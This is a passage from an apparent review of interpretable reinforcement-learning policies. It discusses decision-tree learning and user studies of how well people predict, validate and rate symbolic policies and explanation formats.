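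The low scores for the action dimension are also weak evidence that the number of actions doesn't matter. The action dimension is 18 in Seaquest and between one and six everywhere else, so the forest had little variation to learn from. The three attributes that involve the expert's return or the required return account for 48% of the importance for policy size, more than the state dimension. Kohler and colleagues explain that a task is probably easy if the expert greatly exceeds the required return. However, returns are in the thousands for some environments and below 20 for others, so these attributes may simply indicate which environment a policy came from.

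The failure on Seaquest may be due to the imitation method rather than the game. In the 2025 paper, Kohler and colleagues ran the imitation procedure only five times per method on the Atari games, compared with 50 on classic control, and the resulting policies scored lower than their experts on average. In their 2024 paper, which included Seaquest, oblique trees with 64 nodes matched or exceeded the networks on six of eight Atari games, including Asterix and Space Invaders, and had comparable scores on the other two. For that paper they first removed the constant features, a step that isn't reported in the 2025 paper. They also compared the trees with their own networks, whereas in 2025 they required a fixed score of 2,000, so a tree could have passed the earlier test and failed the later one.

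A policy can also count as solving a task with a much lower return than the expert's. The 2025 paper requires a return of 3,000 on HalfCheetah, so Ringer and Tokic's tree would count as solving it with 5,023, even though that is 44% below its network's return. On Walker2d their tree scored 1,815, which meets their own threshold of 1,500 but not the 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues require. Claims that a readable policy solves an environment should therefore include the threshold and the expert's return.

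The policy class with the best trade-off between return and simplicity varied by environment, with a small neural network best in LunarLander and a tree best in Pong. In LunarLander, simplifying the policy up to a certain point did not reduce the return. Only sufficiently simple policies solved Pong, which Kohler and colleagues attribute to better generalisation.

The shape of the boundaries could explain the difference. In Pong, much depends on whether the ball is above or below the paddle. In LunarLander, the right action depends on speed relative to height and tilt relative to rotation, which suggests slanted boundaries in several variables. *ReShap* offers some support for this. It compares trees with logistic regression, which has slanted boundaries because it picks actions by weighted sums of all the variables. For one LunarLander agent, the tree kept 81.8% of the network's return and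 logistic regression kept 99.1%. For another, the figures were 45.6% and 198.4%, although the tree agreed with the network in more states (78.0% compared with 73.0%). The second network was probably poor, since a simple imitation nearly doubled its return. Ringer and Tokic's result shows that trees can also do well in LunarLander, but theirs could have up to 1,024 leaves.

### Why it is hard to learn a tree directly

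Imitation can miss a short optimal policy. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) show this in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* with a grid of four cells. The agent can move in four directions and gets a reward for every action it takes in the bottom-right goal cell. A tree with one test is optimal: if the agent is in the left column, go right; otherwise, go down.

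Once the agent is in the goal cell, several actions may be equally good. If the expert chooses "left" there, it uses three different actions overall. It is still optimal, but no one-test tree can copy it exactly, because such a tree has only two leaves. When the expert broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the optimal one-test tree. When the expert always chose the first action on its list, VIPER found it less often. Mansour and colleagues similarly observe that two optimal policies in mazes can require trees of different depths.

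The obvious alternative is to learn the tree directly from rewards. This avoids the expert's arbitrary choices, but a fixed set of examples is no more sufficient here than in imitation, as *SPOT* (2025) points out. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* proposed a way around this, in which the agent builds the tree while it acts. Applied to the small grid, it works like this:

1. At the start of each decision, the agent knows only that it could be anywhere in the grid.
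2. It can test a feature, for example whether x is at most 1. The answer narrows down where it could be. This corresponds to a node of the tree.
3. When it has tested enough, it moves. This corresponds to a leaf.
4. After the move, the agent's knowledge returns to "anywhere in the grid", and the next decision starts at the root.

The agent's choices may depend only on what the tests have revealed. If it could also see its actual position, it wouldn't need the tests, and its behaviour wouldn't define a tree. It also can't remember earlier decisions. Kohler and colleagues show that learning under these restrictions is the same problem as learning to act under partial observation without memory. Although the environment is fully observable, the agent has to act as if it couldn't see most of the state.

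This makes learning harder in several ways. The value of being "anywhere in the grid" depends on which cells the agent tends to be in, which depends on its policy, so changing one part of the policy can alter the values of all the others. The best choice on average can also be wrong for a particular cell. In the top right cell the agent should go straight down, but it hasn't yet observed that it is there, so the best tree makes it test first. An agent without memory can also sometimes do better by acting at random. In the grid, an agent that randomly goes right or down will always reach the goal eventually without any tests, but its policy isn't an ordinary decision tree. In general, finding the best deterministic policy without memory is NP-hard.

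Kohler and colleagues examined how much this matters in practice. Each test takes up a time step, so they gave the agent a bonus for testing and tried 100 values between 0 and 1. The one-test tree is optimal throughout this range. They ran each of several standard algorithms 100 times at every value. At a bonus of 0.5, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, almost always produced a tree with no tests. Such a tree repeats one action forever and can reach the goal from only half of the cells.

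They then tried many different settings for the algorithms, with a million training steps per run. Q-learning found the optimal tree in 3% of runs. When the agent could see its position, Q-learning found the optimal policy in 50% of runs. Variants that used the true position only during training did better than the standard versions but still failed most of the time.

In a classification task, by contrast, the algorithms learned the optimal tree reliably. There the agent's answers don't affect which examples it sees next. Kohler and colleagues conclude that partial observation is the main obstacle. The comparison supports this, but a classification task also lacks the delayed consequences that make control difficult. The comparison within the grid is more informative because the environment stays the same and only the agent's view of it changes.

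A grid with four cells is a very small test, so the supplement to the paper adds CartPole, with trees of at most two levels and a maximum score of 200. Direct learning sometimes found good trees, with scores of up to 175, but the trees it found most often scored about 10. These either repeated one push or kept testing the same feature without ever acting. A typical tree learned by imitation scored 185 with a single test of the pole's angular velocity, and the best one scored 200. The imitation results show that CartPole allows a very short policy, so the failures came from the direct learning method rather than the environment.

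Kohler and colleagues recommend either imitation or trees whose structure is fixed before training, so that only the tests and actions are learned. SYMPOL, the method that produced the DistShift tree, fixes the structure in advance. This avoids artificially restricting what the agent can observe, but the designer has to choose the tree's size before knowing how large a tree the environment requires. A tree that is too small can't represent a good policy, and one that is too large may have to be pruned afterwards.

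## Testing whether people can predict what a policy does

The most direct way to test what a reader can do with a policy is Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, in which people predict the policy's action. Leaf counts, running times and returns describe only the policy itself. Only a few studies have tried forward simulation with symbolic policies, and they omit either people's accuracy or the comparisons needed to interpret it.

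### Running a forward-prediction test

A useful test needs some decisions in advance, and each one guards against a particular mistake.

1. Recruit people who resemble the intended readers. The developers know what the policy is supposed to do and may answer from that knowledge.
2. Decide whether the policy stays in view. If it does, the test measures how well people can follow it. If the experimenter takes it away after a study period, the test measures what they have learned, which matters more for an operator who has no time to look things up.
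3. Choose typical states from recorded episodes, rare states that lead to unusual actions, and pairs of states on either side of a boundary. With typical states alone, a vague idea of the policy may be enough. The pairs show whether people use the actual threshold. Fix the selection before anyone takes the test, so that nobody can drop awkward questions later.
4. Give practice questions with feedback, using a different policy. Otherwise some errors will come from the notation or the answer sheet.
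5. Show the states in random order and record the action, the time and the participant's confidence. The time exposes answers that are right but too slow for the job. Confidence identifies the errors that a reader wouldn't notice.
6. Give a control group the same states and a description of the task, but not the policy.
7. Work out what someone would score by guessing at random and by always giving the most common action.

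The control group matters because people can often guess a sensible action without reading the policy. With the nine-number MountainCar policy, random guessing gets a third of the answers right. But if the test draws states evenly from all velocities and all positions up to 0.41, someone who always answers with the direction the car is moving will be right about 79% of the time. A group that scores 80% while reading the policy may have learned nothing from it.

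A better choice of states makes the guess less successful:

| Kind of state | Position | Velocity | Guess from direction | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | −0.5 | 0.03 | right | right |
| Typical | −0.9 | −0.03 | left | left |
| Boundary | −0.5 | −0.010 | left | left |
| Boundary | −0.5 | −0.008 | left | right |
| Rare | 0.0 | 0.06 | right | none |
| Rare | 0.3 | 0.02 | right | left |

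The guess is now right only three times out of six. A test with so many unusual states no longer estimates how well people would predict the agent in ordinary use, so the report should give a separate score for each kind of state. Suppose typical states make up 95% of an agent's steps, and readers predict the action correctly in 96% of these but in only 40% of the others. They would predict about 93% of all actions correctly, but that single figure would not show how poorly they do in the states where the policy is most likely to surprise them.

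Always guessing the most common action can be an even stronger baseline. One of the MsPacman agents in *ReShap* chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so anyone who always answered "8" would get a perfect score.

The number of questions also matters. If MountainCar states are drawn evenly, someone who guesses from the car's direction has a 39% chance of getting four out of four questions right, but less than a 1% chance of getting 20 out of 20.

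Longer tests take a lot of participants' time, especially if they have to understand a whole game. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 people without AI training answered questions about a game-playing agent at 14 decision points. They had 12 minutes for the first and 8 for each of the others, almost two hours in total. At each point they first saw the game state alone, so they could form a view before an explanation influenced it. The explanations were maps of what the agent attended to and bars for the rewards it expected, so the study is useful for designing a test but isn't evidence about symbolic policies. It randomly assigned a type of explanation to each session rather than to each person, which is practical but means that anything peculiar to one session can affect the comparison.

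A comparison between two forms of policy also has to use policies that behave the same way. The nine-number MountainCar formulas and the equivalent three-line rule list would be suitable. If one group got the formulas and the other got the list, a difference in their scores would come from how the policy is written. The difference could also come from what the policies do if one group got a tree for one policy and the other got a formula for a different policy.

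### A tree, a decision list and a simplified network

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three forms of policy for cart-pole. They gave 15 people a decision tree, a decision list (also called a rule list) and a simplified neural network. For each form, participants traced the policy to predict its action in five states. They then rated the form on seven-point scales, with statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow".

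People rated both the tree and the list higher than the network, and they completed the five predictions faster with them. All four differences were significant at p < 0.0001. The results for time were also very consistent across participants. Silva and colleagues used Friedman's test, which ranks the three forms for each person, and got a statistic of 26, compared with a maximum of 30 if the forms' order by time had been the same for all 15 participants.

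Silva and colleagues don't report how many of the 225 predictions were right. They used the ratings to test whether trees and lists are more interpretable, and the times to test whether they are more efficient. A participant who rushed through the tree, got every action wrong and found it easy to follow would therefore count in the tree's favour. The ratings measure how interpretable participants found the policies, which can differ from the accuracy of their predictions.

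The simplified network was also closer to a formula than to the networks that usually control agents, because it had no activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) and could only compute weighted sums of its inputs. Silva and colleagues also reduced its weights to binary values to make the arithmetic easier and less frustrating. People were still slower with it and liked it less. When they later saw the full version, they consistently said they would have given up. This fits the earlier user studies of classifiers that Kohler and colleagues used to check their proxies, in which people understood trees more easily than equations.

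It is less certain how much of the difference comes from the policies' form, because the three policies also behaved differently. The tree had an average return of 499.5 out of 500 and the list 414.4, while the network in the study was a simplified version of one that scored 500. The experiment also covered only one task, with four numbers in the state. It supports the claim that people work faster with small trees and lists than with weighted sums, but it doesn't support claims about trees with hundreds of leaves.

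### Four questions about one MsPacman tree

Two later studies asked people to predict which actions a tree would choose in MsPacman. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* tested 30 participants, all with training in reinforcement learning. *ReShap*, which shares two authors with that paper, tested 50. The designs are otherwise nearly identical. Each person saw one tree, answered four questions about the action it would choose and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The researchers also recorded response times.

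A study that tests only one representation can't show how it compares with others. If participants got 90% of the actions right with a tree, they might have got 95% with a rule list or 60% with a set of formulas. The researchers chose the tree because it performed better than the original agent and had the clearest rules, and because they wanted to limit the burden on participants. Those are reasonable grounds, but the study could have tested whether the tree's rules were the clearest. Both papers acknowledge the narrow scope and suggest studies with several forms of policy. The abstract of the SILVER paper still describes the method as "substantially improving transparency and human understanding", although showing an improvement would require a comparison.

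Neither study describes a control group without the tree. MsPacman has nine actions, so random guessing would get 11% right. However, the example leaf in *ReShap* lists only four actions for the agent. Someone who knew this and guessed among the four would get 25% right, and could do better by favouring the most common one.

Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few questions. If fifty people each answer four questions, their 200 answers are enough to estimate fairly well how hard those questions are. But a tree with three levels of tests can have eight leaves, and four questions reach at most half of them, so any mistakes people would make in the other branches go undetected.

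The questions in *ReShap* have a more serious problem. Each one gives values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree that the paper names as their basis starts by testing feature 13, so a participant with that tree couldn't have taken the first step. The values are also mostly in the thousands, whereas the thresholds in the paper's example path are all below 21.

The questions fit the tree from the SILVER paper much better. Its example path checks whether feature 12 is below 14,173, feature 4 is below 2,305 and feature 2 is below 6,695, and chooses action 7 if all three are. In the second *ReShap* question, the values are 6,893, 765 and 6,188, so the answer would be action 7. In the other three questions, feature 12 is above the threshold, so they leave this path at the first test.

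The participants therefore probably worked with the older tree or one very like it. If so, their answers aren't evidence about the tree that the rest of *ReShap* evaluates. The two trees could be quite different, because the older method fitted its tree to 36 selected states, while the newer one uses every state the agent visited. *ReShap* presents the answers, times and trust ratings as charts in an appendix, and its discussion section covers only return and fidelity. The researchers should confirm which tree the participants saw before anyone relies on the charts.

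Even with the right tree, a high score would show that people can follow the tree's unnamed features to an action, but it would be weak evidence that they understand how the agent plays.

### Longer rules and new concepts

None of these studies varied the size of a policy, so they can't show how much harder a larger one is to use. Some evidence comes from earlier work on classifiers by Lage and colleagues (2019), who studied how people use unordered rule sets in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. According to Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Lage and colleagues found that response time and satisfaction were highly correlated with the size of the rules (both the number of cases and the length of each) and the number of "cognitive chunks" (newly defined concepts that the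 reader has to take in).

This matters for the choice of predicates. In the simplified Pong game discussed earlier, the predicate "the ball will pass above the paddle" replaced 17 tests with one, which shortened the policy but added a new concept. If length and new concepts both take readers time, the predicate should save time for readers who use it often or already know what it means, but may not for those who see it only once. An experimenter could check this by timing people when they first use the predicate and again after some practice.

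Wang and colleagues use the same properties as proxies for a different purpose. They want to know which kinds of small neural network are easiest to interpret. To find out, they fit a decision tree to the activity of each neuron, so that the tree describes the situations in which the neuron responds. Then they count the tree's paths, the tests on each path and the new symbols. For HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, one type of network had these averages:

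| Per neuron | Neural circuit policy | Five other types of network |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | 3.94 | 5.62 to 6.00 |
| Tests per path | 2.08 | 2.52 to 2.58 |
| New symbols | 2.72 | 3.92 to 4.20 |

The neural circuit policy also did best on measures of whether each neuron deals with a separate behaviour. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more specialised neurons are more interpretable for humans. But a computer produced the counts, and the evidence linking them to people comes from an experiment with a different kind of rule. Someone would plausibly need less time to read four paths than six, but only a test with people could show whether they would also be better at predicting what the robot does.

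Studies also need to measure response time separately from accuracy. A reader may take twice as long over a rule with twice as many conditions and still answer correctly. That delay would be a serious problem for an operator but a small one for an auditor who has a week.

### Judging whether a specification is good enough

The auditor's task is difficult because she has to decide whether the rules will produce an acceptable outcome in every case, not just predict the next action. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested people on a task of this kind, using specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. Its operator G ("globally") requires a condition to hold throughout a period, and F ("finally") requires it to hold at some point during it.

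A specification of this kind sets conditions that a whole plan must meet, and a planning program may choose any plan that meets them, whereas a policy determines the actions directly.

The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. For each specification, participants chose one of three answers:

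- The specification is valid, meaning that every plan that satisfies it wins the game for blue.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose.

Siu and colleagues classed 13 of the 62 participants as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Everyone received instructions on the game and the notation, and practice questions with feedback. Each person then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. The specifications were shown as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. To encourage care, Siu and colleagues paid 67 cents for each correct answer and an extra $25 for the best result.

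Participants answered an average of 13.6 out of 30 questions correctly (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was clearly better than guessing randomly among the three answers, which would get 10 right on average. But it was no better on average than answering "valid" every time, which would be expected to get 15 right because half of the specifications were valid.

They mostly erred by accepting invalid specifications. They were right significantly more often than wrong on valid specifications, but wrong more often than right, and by a larger margin, on specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. Wrongly accepting a specification is the worse kind of error for an auditor, because she would approve rules that allow the failure she is supposed to prevent.

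The format made no significant difference. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people did not do reliably better with indented text or a tree than with the raw formula. Complexity had no significant effect either, over a range of 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. A larger study or longer specifications might still reveal an effect of format or length, but these results suggest that rewriting a formula in English is not enough to make it easy to validate. They are also compatible with the finding of Lage and colleagues, which concerned time and satisfaction.

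Familiarity with formal methods helped modestly, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. Siu and colleagues corrected some participants' self-ratings of familiarity because a few people had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. Education was significant in the main analysis, but its simple rank correlation with the score was not.

Participants were only slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, by 0.09 standard deviations, so their confidence was little help in finding the errors. A manager who asked a second person to check only the answers participants doubted would miss most of the mistakes.

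### Why validation is harder than prediction

An invented specification for the same game shows what makes the task difficult. It has two conditions, both over the first 20 steps:

- F: blue is on the flag's square.
- G: blue is not on a red agent's square.

Both conditions are easy to understand, and anyone could check whether a given plan satisfies them. But they don't require blue to bring the flag home, so a plan that picks up the flag and then stands still satisfies the specification without winning. A reader who imagines a sensible plan will probably include the trip home, find that the plan satisfies both conditions and answer "valid". This may partly explain the affirmation bias, though the experiment didn't test it.

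A reader can predict an action by following one path through a policy, but to validate a specification she has to consider every plan it permits. If blue can move in four directions or stay put, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of 20 moves. She can show that the specification is invalid by finding one losing plan. To confirm that it is valid, she needs an argument that rules out all losing plans at once, and she also has to notice conditions that are missing from the text.

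Earlier experiments with trained readers point to the same gap between reading a formula and reasoning with it. In one by Bollin and colleagues, as summarised by Siu and colleagues, students in a course on formal specification recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63%. In studies by Greenman and colleagues, people trained in a related temporal logic tended to translate formulas into English well, but had many misconceptions when translating English into formulas.

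The 45% result doesn't carry over directly to symbolic policies. A deterministic tree leaves less behaviour undetermined than a specification does, and a person can run it to see what happens. Still, someone approving a tree faces a similar problem, because she must judge all the states the agent may reach and how the environment will respond. A reader could predict every action of the MountainCar policy correctly without realising that it wastes steps near the flag. In the DistShift tree described earlier, each test was readable, but the reader had to notice that the agent wasn't looking for the goal.

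Claims that formal specifications are interpretable are seldom tested with experiments of either kind. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret their specifications, but none had tested this with anyone other than its authors.

A policy intended for an auditor therefore needs its own test. As suggested for the DistShift tree, the test could mix sound and faulty policies. The experimenter would state the required outcome, and anyone who rejects a policy would have to describe a case in which it fails, since a correct "no" could be a guess. The report should give separate scores for sound and faulty policies, because someone who approves everything would score 100% on the sound policies and 0% on the faulty ones. With equal numbers of each, a combined score of 50% would hide her failure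 to detect any faults.

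## How readers differ, and why their ratings can mislead

Programmers, drivers and safety inspectors may all have to read the same policy, and a format that suits one group may confuse another. Asking readers which format they find easiest to understand measures perceived interpretability, but people can give a high rating to a policy whose actions they predict badly.

### One driving policy in four formats

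Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, collected both ratings and predictions from 231 people recruited online. The policy, which controlled a simulated car on a three-lane highway, was a decision tree with seven tests and eight leaves, and every path had three tests. An online worker had written it for an earlier project by filling in a blank tree with ready-made conditions and actions, so its terms were meaningful from the start.

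Each participant received the policy in one of four formats:

- a diagram of the tree
- basic text, which describes the tree in a paragraph
- simplified text, with plainer wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

All four contain the same rules, so any difference in the results should come from the presentation, unlike in the cart-pole study described earlier.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. It crashed at the end of one version and reached a finish line in the other, although the policy was the same in both. They then watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, such as moving right and speeding up. They had five options, including "none of the above". Next, they received the policy and repeated the prediction task. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire.

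The first round measured how well people could predict the car after only watching it, a baseline that the MsPacman studies lacked. But no group did the second round without the policy, so some of the improvement between rounds may come from practice. This matters less for comparisons between formats, because every group had the same practice.

### A score that includes confidence

Participants also rated their confidence in each prediction. Tambwekar and Gombolay combined these ratings with the answers in one score:

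score = Σ c(after) × δ(after) − Σ c(before) × δ(before).

Each sum runs over the four questions. The value of δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, while c is the confidence, which rises in steps of 0.2 from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). The score can therefore range from −8 to 8. An invented participant might have these results:

| Question | Before seeing the policy | After seeing the policy |
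|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, 0.6 | right, 0.8 |
| 2 | wrong, 0.4 | right, 0.6 |
| 3 | wrong, 0.6 | wrong, 1.0 |
| 4 | right, 0.4 | right, 0.8 |
| Sum | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The score is 1.2. It would have been 1.6 if the participant had been only moderately sure (0.6) of the wrong answer to the third question, so the formula penalises confident errors. This makes sense for an operator, who is more likely to act on a prediction she feels sure about.

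But the score can also rise when predictions don't improve. Someone who gets every question wrong in both rounds, but goes from extremely confident to not confident at all, gains 3.2 points. Realising that one doesn't understand a policy is useful, but it isn't the same as understanding it. The number of correct answers, which Tambwekar and Gombolay also report, is easier to interpret.

The questionnaire has 16 statements about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use. Tambwekar and Gombolay adapted it from a survey of online services based on the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard way to study whether people will adopt a technology. None of the statements is directly about whether the participant understood the policy. They all refer to "this explainable agent", which a participant could take to mean the car, the description of its policy or both. The answers are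 therefore better evidence of whether people would accept the system than of whether they think they understand it.

### Better predictions with the tree, better ratings for text

The table shows the main differences, which Tambwekar and Gombolay estimated with regression models. The standard error indicates how uncertain each estimate is.

| Measure | Comparison | Difference (standard error) | p |
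|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 4, second round | Tree above simplified text | 1.257 (0.374) | < 0.001 |
| Correct answers out of 4, second round | Tree above basic text | 1.138 (0.355) | < 0.01 |
| Prediction score | Tree above simplified text | 2.517 (0.558) | < 0.001 |
| Prediction score | Program above simplified text | 1.414 (0.555) | < 0.05 |
| Perceived usefulness | Simplified text above program | 47.6 (12.5) | < 0.001 |
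| Perceived usefulness | Simplified text above tree | 29.1 (12.5) | < 0.05 |

A lead of 1.257 correct answers is large on a four-question test, although given the standard error, the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from half a question to two questions. The usefulness figures look larger only because Tambwekar and Gombolay transformed the ratings before the analysis, so the difference of 29.1 is not in questionnaire points.

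Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people find text more usable but predict better with a tree. Their evidence that text is more usable than a tree is limited to perceived usefulness, where participants rated simplified text above the tree. Participants rated the tree and both texts easier to use than the program, with no reported difference between the tree and the texts. For intention to use, the only reported difference was between simplified text and the program. The format had no significant effect on trust.

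Ratings and predictions conflict more clearly for the program. Participants found it harder to use than any other format and much less useful than simplified text, yet it improved their prediction scores more than simplified text did. A developer relying on the questionnaire would have dropped the program first.

Presentation can also affect ratings without helping readers to predict. The researchers rewrote the basic text to make it easier to understand, and this simplified text was the only format that participants rated significantly more useful than the tree. But the tree led the simplified text in correct answers by slightly more than it led the basic text, so the rewriting doesn't appear to have improved predictions. Similarly, in the capture-the-flag study by Siu and colleagues, indented English did not reliably help people to judge a specification.

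### Programming experience, learning style and a crash

Experience with computer science affected both ratings and predictions. Tambwekar and Gombolay asked 231 participants to rate their own experience on a four-point scale, and 46 reported having some. Among people with little experience, simplified text did better on the prediction score relative to the tree (by 2.160 points, p < 0.001) and to the program (by 1.436 points, p < 0.05). People with more experience gave the program better ratings relative to the texts for usefulness, ease of use and attitude.

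Inexperienced people may have gained little from the tree. Its lead over simplified text was 2.517 points, and low experience reduced that lead by 2.160. If 2.517 is the lead among experienced people, as it would be in a regression that treats them as the reference group, the lead among the other 185 of the 231 participants was only about 0.4 points. We can't tell from the published coefficients whether this is so, and the finding that people predict better with a tree is therefore best supported for readers with some programming experience.

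Participants' stated preference for visual or verbal learning did not significantly predict their ratings or their scores. One person who received a text description said they were better at visual learning and relied on the video instead. Such a preference can evidently affect whether someone uses a description, but this study gives no reason to assign diagrams to people who call themselves visual learners.

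People whose opening video showed the car reaching the finish line had a significantly better attitude to the agent than people whose video showed it crashing (a difference of 11.986 on a transformed scale, standard error 4.64, p < 0.05). The video had no significant effect on perceived usefulness, ease of use, intention to use or the prediction score. It may have affected trust, but the trust ratings did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test, so Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no firm conclusion.

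The same policy produced both videos, so the difference in attitude can't come from how understandable the policy was. People apparently judged the agent partly by what had just happened to it. When a study compares two policies, participants may give lower ratings to one that crashes in the demonstration, even if they understand both equally well. An experimenter comparing readability should therefore show demonstrations with similar outcomes.

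### One experiment in three papers

Three papers appear to report this same experiment. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) is a preprint of the journal article. An earlier preprint, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), presents a method for turning written instructions into policies and includes a user study. That study also has 231 participants, with the same gender split and the same coefficients to the last printed digit. The data are almost certainly the same, so the earlier preprint doesn't independently confirm the result.

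The 2022 preprint describes the basic text as part of a collection of policy descriptions that people had written, whereas the later versions describe it as the output of a simple grammar or template. This difference affects how far the result generalises, because a clumsy template could make text look worse than it needs to, and a passage written by one person could be unusually good or bad.

In the earlier preprint, low experience reduced the tree's lead over simplified text by 1.012 correct answers and its lead over basic text by 1.043. Under the same assumption about the reference group, the tree's lead among inexperienced people would be about a quarter of a question over simplified text and a tenth of a question over basic text.

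### When preferred explanations help, and when they don't

If readers differ, one could choose a format for each person. Tambwekar and Gombolay recommend this and took part in a project that tried it. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) asked people to direct a simulated car through an unfamiliar city. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction and explained why with a sentence, a small decision tree or a map that highlighted parts of the view. Participants had to notice and reject the roughly 30% of recommendations that were wrong.

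Each explanation in this study covered one recommendation. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, while a search program found the best route, so even the trees did not show the assistant's actual policy. Participants also learned beforehand which features indicated a bad explanation; for example, a recommendation that referred to the weather was wrong. The study therefore tests whether people can spot a suspicious reason, which is different from predicting what a policy will do.

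In the first experiment, 30 people used each type of explanation for three of nine trips. They preferred sentences to maps and maps to trees.

| Explanation | Preference | Wrong advice accepted | Repeated mistakes | Time to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | highest | less than with maps | more than with trees | shorter than with trees |
| Map | middle | more than with sentences | more than with trees | shorter than with trees |
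| Tree | lowest | no significant difference reported | fewest | longest |

Here the most popular format, sentences, also worked well. People accepted less wrong advice with sentences than with maps, and decided faster than with trees. But after making a mistake, people using trees were the least likely to make another on the next decision. Silva and colleagues suggest that trees make it easier to work out what went wrong. The best format therefore depends on whether someone needs to judge one recommendation quickly or learn from an error.

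Silva and colleagues grouped participants by their favourite format and found no sign that people performed best with the one they liked. *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), probably an early report of the same experiment, adds that some participants had strong preferences that went against the majority. Giving everyone the most popular format would disappoint those people, but giving them their favourite wouldn't necessarily improve their decisions.

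A second experiment, with 60 new participants, tested software that tried to take both into account. For each person it kept two sets of probabilities for choosing the next format:

1. The preference probabilities, P, came from answers to whether the participant wanted to see more explanations of that type.
2. The performance probabilities, T, came from the participant's right and wrong turns with each type.
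3. At each junction, a neural network predicted which way the participant would go.
4. The software then combined the two sets as λP + (1 − λ)T. If it expected the right turn, λ was the probability that the network gave to that turn. If it expected a wrong turn, λ was one minus that turn's probability.

Suppose a participant likes maps but makes mistakes with them, so that maps have a probability of 60% under P and 10% under T. If the network assigns a probability of 80% to the correct turn, λ is 0.8 and the participant gets a map with a probability of 50%. If it assigns 80% to a wrong turn, λ is 0.2 and the probability of a map falls to 20%. The software gives more weight to the participant's preference when a mistake seems unlikely, and more weight to what has worked when a mistake seems likely.

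Each participant tried this balanced method and one of four alternatives.

| Alternative | How the balanced method compared |
|---|---|
| Random choice | People preferred it (p = 0.04) and accepted less wrong advice (p = 0.03) |
| Preference only | People accepted less wrong advice (p = 0.02) and made fewer unnecessary moves (p = 0.04), but gave fewer positive reactions during the trips (p = 0.02) |
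| Performance only | No significant differences in preference |
| Sentences only | No significant differences in preference or performance |

The comparison with the preference-only method shows that giving people what they ask for can lead them to accept more bad advice. Ratings also depend on when one asks for them. Participants reacted more positively to the preference-only method during the trips, but afterwards they tended to say the balanced method suited their preferences better. Silva and colleagues suspect that people cared more about finishing the task than about getting their favourite format.

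Silva and colleagues also conclude that the balanced method does no worse than sentences alone, which was the best single format in the first experiment. That conclusion is too strong, because 60 people divided equally among four comparisons would put only about 15 in each, and a study that small can easily miss a real difference. They themselves note that some large differences may have failed to reach significance because of the sample size.

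To recognise a mistake, the software also had to know the best turn, which may be hard to determine on a real road. This would be less of a problem when testing how well people understand a deterministic symbolic policy, because the right answer is whatever action the policy picks, and a computer can always work that out.

### Why ratings drift from understanding

Familiarity is one reason. Almost everyone reads prose every day, but few people read programs, so prose feels easier before anyone has tried to use it. In the highway study, several people with little programming experience found the program confusing, and one called it "functionally useless". Familiarity with a notation can also help people predict what a policy will do, so it isn't a misleading reason to like the notation. Familiarity with the subject is riskier. Experienced drivers may read that the car "changes lane when the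 road ahead is blocked" and assume that it checks its mirrors first, because they do so themselves. They would find the sentence clear, and might never discover that the policy has no such check.

A related problem is that people can mistake a plausible rule for one they understand. Compare two invented rules:

- If the gap is under 15 m, brake.
- If the gap is under 15 m, the car in front is slowing down and the next lane is occupied, brake.

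The second rule may well seem more convincing because it resembles a careful driver's reasoning, but it applies in fewer situations. A stationary car in front isn't slowing down, for instance, so the rule doesn't make the agent brake. Psychologists have found a similar effect, called the conjunction fallacy, in which people sometimes judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. This suggests that extra conditions could make a rule seem more plausible, even though they take longer to read.

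If so, readers could give decision trees higher ratings because of the irrelevant conditions that often appear on their paths. A path that checks the gap, the speed and the lane looks more thorough than one that checks only the gap, even if the speed and lane don't affect the action. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same policy, once with the irrelevant conditions and once without. If readers rated the longer version higher but were no better at predicting its actions, its only advantage would be plausibility.

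Overconfidence makes these errors harder to notice, because a reader who feels that a policy makes sense has little reason to check it. In the study by Siu and colleagues, people were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Michel–Delétie and Sarker cite evidence that people who work with an AI system can decide faster but less accurately when it provides explanations. They also warn that explanations that aren't particularly useful can still increase public acceptance, which can lead people to rely on a system too much.

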